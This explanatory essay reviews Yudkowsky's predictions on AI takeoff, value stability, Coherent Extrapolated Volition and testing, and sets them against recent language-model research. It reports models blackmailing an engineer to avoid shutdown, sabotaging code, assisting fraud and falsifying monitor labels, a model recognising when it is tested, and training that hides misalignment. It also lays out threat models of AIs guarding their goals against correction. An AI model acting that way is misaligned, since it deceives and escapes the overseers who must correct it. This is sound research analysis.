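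Yudkowsky still thought that an AI well past humans in every respect would tend to improve itself rapidly, or "foom", because it could find plenty to improve in its own code. A participant answered that current learning algorithms might already be close to the best possible, so the AI would find only marginal gains. Yudkowsky also allowed that an AI could be superhuman at engineering proteins but built not to want to improve itself.

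This is a bigger concession than it may look. On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that, on his analysis, "shouldn't happen". In one, programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that they could reach the level of an average human this way, and said that even this would count against him to some degree. The full outcome is a fair description of how language models have developed. Their abilities are too uneven to place on a single scale, but in 2025 models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. This puts them well past the average human in at least one kind of thinking that matters for AI theory.

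The ceiling in point 2 is doubtful for the same reason. Today's leading systems could very likely write a decent AI textbook, yet no foom has followed. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he meant a mind that understands its own design, and that no human or machine yet has that kind of understanding of why large language models work. This reading is probably closer to what he had in mind, but it makes the ceiling much less useful as a warning, because nobody could tell in advance when an AI had reached it.

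Byrnes defends a sudden and local takeoff on other grounds. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a different and fairly simple learning algorithm, like the one he thinks the human cortex uses. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI to human level. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but this AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go, and would look irrelevant until it had nearly done so. From then, Byrnes estimates, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and two years or less. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, which would only shorten an already short period.

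Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a new kind of AI would first appear in a worse version. Developers would run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models, so it would continue the existing trend. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research, using far more hardware, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also estimated that a program like AlphaGo Zero needs some 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one.

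Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 3% that a small team with little hardware would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group got there. He gave about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI can fully automate AI research. His case seems stronger than Byrnes's, because inventors usually get a bad version of a thing working first. Byrnes's best answer is that language models would already be better at everything a bad version of the kind of AI he has in mind could do, so people would ignore it.

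On the gradual view, none of this requires a special event. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's model as a chain of inventions over decades, from gears to steam engines to railways, each a starting point for the next. AI that helps with AI research would be another such invention. Gradual change could still be fast. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and even the four-year doubling would be far faster than anything in economic history.

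The most telling measure is how much compute a lab needs to match its own model of a year earlier. If that figure falls faster and faster as AI takes over the research, Yudkowsky's loop is real. If AI does nearly all of the research and the figure keeps falling at the old rate, Hanson was right that other things hold the loop back. The test of locality is whether the first lab to automate its research widens its lead over the second. Smooth progress in language models is weak evidence against Byrnes, who expects it to continue until a different kind of AI arrives. He would be wrong if a language model did something he says none ever will, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

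## Friendly AI: choosing an AI's values and making them last

People will have to live with the goals of any AI that outgrows human control, whether it does so in a week or ten years. Points 4 to 12 of the list together argue that the builders must pick good values for the AI, and that those values must survive every change it later makes to itself. Yudkowsky thought well-meaning builders would usually fail at both tasks, because both are technical problems.

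### Drift, then freeze

In the default case, the AI's goals drift while it improves itself haphazardly, then stop changing once it is clever enough to protect them. An AI has reason to protect its goals if it chooses actions by how well it expects the results to score on a fixed measure, called a utility function. It would judge any change to that measure by the measure it has now. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if it dropped that goal, so it would keep the goal. One commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* made essentially this argument. Another asked why a vastly superior mind would question everything about itself except its goals, when people manage to question theirs. The first commenter's argument seems right for an AI built around an explicit utility function. People aren't built that way, and language models may not be either, so an AI with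 a looser set of motives might keep changing for a long time.

In the desired case, the builders can guarantee the values through "a billion sequential self-modifications". Arithmetic shows why Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee rather than a good track record. If each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of spoiling the values, they survive a billion changes only about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per change must be about one in a hundred billion. Researchers would have to observe some 300 billion changes without a failure to establish that with 95% confidence. These figures assume that nobody repairs the damage. If the AI or its makers can notice and reverse drift, they can tolerate a much higher error rate.

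### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The guarantee is useless unless the values are worth keeping. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, started from the gap between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A gives him what he asked for and not what he wanted. Yudkowsky called the deeper want his "volition", and proposed that an AI work out the volition of humanity roughly like this:

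1. It builds a model of each person from whatever it can learn, possibly including a full readout of their brain.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by that wish once the hatred faded, the murder doesn't count as his volition.
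3. It keeps track of how shaky each prediction is. A wish may be unpredictable or self-contradictory, or so remote from Fred's present thinking that nobody could explain it to him.
4. It looks for wishes that agree. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about.
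5. It acts on the result, which may mean replacing itself with a completely different program. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it stops and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

Yudkowsky was already revising the fourth step when he published, but he cared more about the last step. He meant CEV as a way to ask what humanity wants, so the programmers would not have to know the answer or even get the question perfectly right.

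Yudkowsky had several reasons for not giving an AI its programmers' own values. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI with ten good moral rules would ignore everything the rules left out. For example, it might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Moral views also change. An American of 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, and people today are probably wrong in ways they can't yet see.

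Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who honestly want to avoid ruining the future, and asked what advice he could give them that they might accept. Telling them to give up Islam would be as pointless as their telling him to adopt it. Each side could only recommend a procedure that might correct mistakes its users don't know they are making. Because everyone makes such mistakes, he concluded that he should follow the same advice.

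### Who gave the builders the right?

Hanson wasn't satisfied, and wrote under the 2008 post that "even very meta loves are loves". In his view, an AI that serves the considered wishes of humanity still serves something its builder chose to love, and many people would regard an attempt to put it in charge of the world as an act of war against them.

Yudkowsky replied that "love" suggests wanting particular things, as one wants cookies. He said he wanted to put everyone's considered values into effect because he was trying to be fair, not because he happened to enjoy it. A person who freely divides a pie among three people behaves better than one who grabs all of it, he argued, even though both act on their own values.

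The pie example is a better reply to the charge of greed than to the charge of war, because the other two people never agreed that this man should cut the pie. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped that CEV would remove the motive to fight over the first powerful AI, but that requires rivals to trust the builders and accept a procedure that nobody has fully specified. As another commenter pointed out, any group that dislikes how a project is going has a reason to finish its own AI first and worry about friendliness later.

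Phil Goetz, another regular critic, objected to the idea of steering how values develop. He thought competition between groups with different values had developed them well so far, and that averaging today's values would be a poor substitute. CEV's defenders answered that CEV could lead to its own abolition, but Goetz was worried about who would decide that.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected to the word "extrapolated". He argued that there are as many possible ways for a mind to grow morally as to be intelligent, and that the good ones are probably just as rare. Theorists of intelligence can draw on the mathematics of probability, decision and causation, but there is nothing comparable for moral growth. Yudkowsky scorned researchers who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding it, and Dai accused him of treating morality the same way.

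Yudkowsky answered that the two problems differ because intelligence has a simple test, whether it works, so an AI that starts with some ability to learn can correct its own mistakes by watching the world. Human morality, he argued, exists only in human brains, so an AI must learn it by scanning them or by studying what people have written. Wei Dai replied that people should still try to understand morality themselves, because if they let an AI extrapolate their morals by a process they don't understand, they have no grounds for expecting a good result. He also suggested that builders might do better to secure a few of the most important values than to risk losing them all by trying to preserve every one.

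Wei Dai made the stronger argument. Yudkowsky explained where an AI could find the information but not what it should do with it, which is the problem CEV was supposed to solve.

### From proofs to public warnings

In 2004 Yudkowsky called keeping an AI's goals stable "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". The problem turned out to be harder, and in 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described what they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

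If an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, it needs such a proof before it builds a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it must prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI must prove that any action its own rules prove safe really is safe.

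Löb's theorem rules this out. If a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. So a system that could prove this for every X could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) concludes that a machine planning to rewrite itself can't even prove that its current reasoning is sound. It could safely build a successor with slightly weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before, which is a serious problem over a billion generations.

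Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set strength. Others have continued to work on the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid this. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work alongside recent systems for automating scientific research.

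*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised a more basic objection. AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and an agent's proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations because they depend on assumed probabilities. The objection has held up as a forecast, since none of today's leading systems acts only on proof. But statistical confidence in each change doesn't provide the guarantee in point 5, because small risks add up over a very long series of changes.

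In 2013, the institute still planned to solve the problem itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness, "so our mission: just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map the open theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them. In its December 2020 strategy update, the institute reported that the main research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In its January 2024 update, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time.

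Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AIs through training rather than design them piece by piece, so the AIs acquire drives that nobody chose, and they call for an international halt. This is close to point 4, except that ordinary training does the damage before the AI has modified itself. They compare training to natural selection, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced people who use contraception. The comparison is weaker for language models, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, while a model trained on human writing has learned human moral concepts and its goals could form around them.

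Yudkowsky also became less ambitious about CEV, and in his 2022 essay on "AGI ruin" he called it out of reach for a first attempt at powerful AI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett quotes him as saying there that even "please don't disassemble literally everyone" is too hard a goal for present techniques. Barnett reads CEV as an aspiration for an ideal world, not the minimum needed to survive. If that is right, an AI could fall far short of point 5 without being a catastrophe.

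### Can English describe an AI's values?

AI companies now describe in English how their models should behave, which point 11 seems to forbid. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a long statement of how Claude should behave and why. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) sets out the behaviour the company wants under five values, including honesty, care and faithfulness to what people intend. The companies also write these documents themselves, which is hard to reconcile with points 6 and 7.

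Barnett argued that language models undercut an old claim of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. In his view, they had presented two separate tasks as hard. The first was to produce a usable function that rates how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would, and the second was to make an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first, because people could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible moral judgement back.

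Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly old examples. In one of his essays, someone wishes for their mother to be away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. He called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. GPT-4 doesn't often take requests too literally in this way.

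Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans approve of. He said the hard part was giving it the right preferences, and that complicated values make this harder because there is more to get wrong. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another defender said that phoning a random stranger to ask what is good would also provide a short description of human values, but that nobody thinks this solves the problem. Critics answered that the stranger knows little about the decision, while an AI can draw on moral knowledge in the same network that does its planning.

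Yudkowsky is right that knowing human values is different from caring about them, and Barnett never denied it. But one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that they had not expected AI to understand language this well before it could match people at science. This matters because if an AI understands human values while it is still weak, its builders can use that understanding when they train it. In 2008, Yudkowsky told Wei Dai that an AI might learn morality from people's written words, which is more or less how language models learned it.

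Point 11 therefore looks wrong if it means that builders can't use English to tell an AI what they want. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because the AI's values are whatever training has left in the network, not the document itself. Nobody can yet read those values directly from the network.

### Testing

The builders can try to find out by testing, but Yudkowsky said that would not be enough. The best recent evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it still misbehaved.

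| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have about the same scores, but the advice looks much less like the test, since a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps them think. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on audits it had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most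 of it in place.

This supports Yudkowsky's view of testing, and counts somewhat against his view of what English explanations can do. Two models can get the same good score on a test while one of them behaves worse everywhere else. But training on ordinary prose that explained the reasons for good behaviour also improved behaviour in situations the training never mentioned. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was aimed at blackmail.

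There are other reasons to distrust a good score. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% for misalignment, but it recognized when it was being tested. It was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitations of the blackmail test. Models also still misbehave in other situations. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs.

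Anthropic's researchers have also become more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments on Sonnet 4 showed that some methods generalise much better than others, but Lindsey's account suggests that the better methods haven't solved the problem. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect what happens inside the network, which might eventually provide evidence that testing can't.

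Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most present models fairly well aligned. He says that choosing between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be close, but that he would probably pick Claude's. Hubinger works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also says he is still very worried about future systems.

None of these tests involves an AI that rewrites itself and can refuse correction. When Anthropic finds a bad result, it can change the training and try again, and Yudkowsky was worried about the point at which that stops being possible. The closest researchers can now come to studying value drift is to test whether good behaviour survives further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that it did, and even improved, but the further training was itself aimed at making the model harmless. Anthropic's *Automated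 researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which AI agents devised the alignment training, did not test whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks. A better test of point 4 would be to train a well-behaved model hard for ability alone, then audit it in situations it had never seen.
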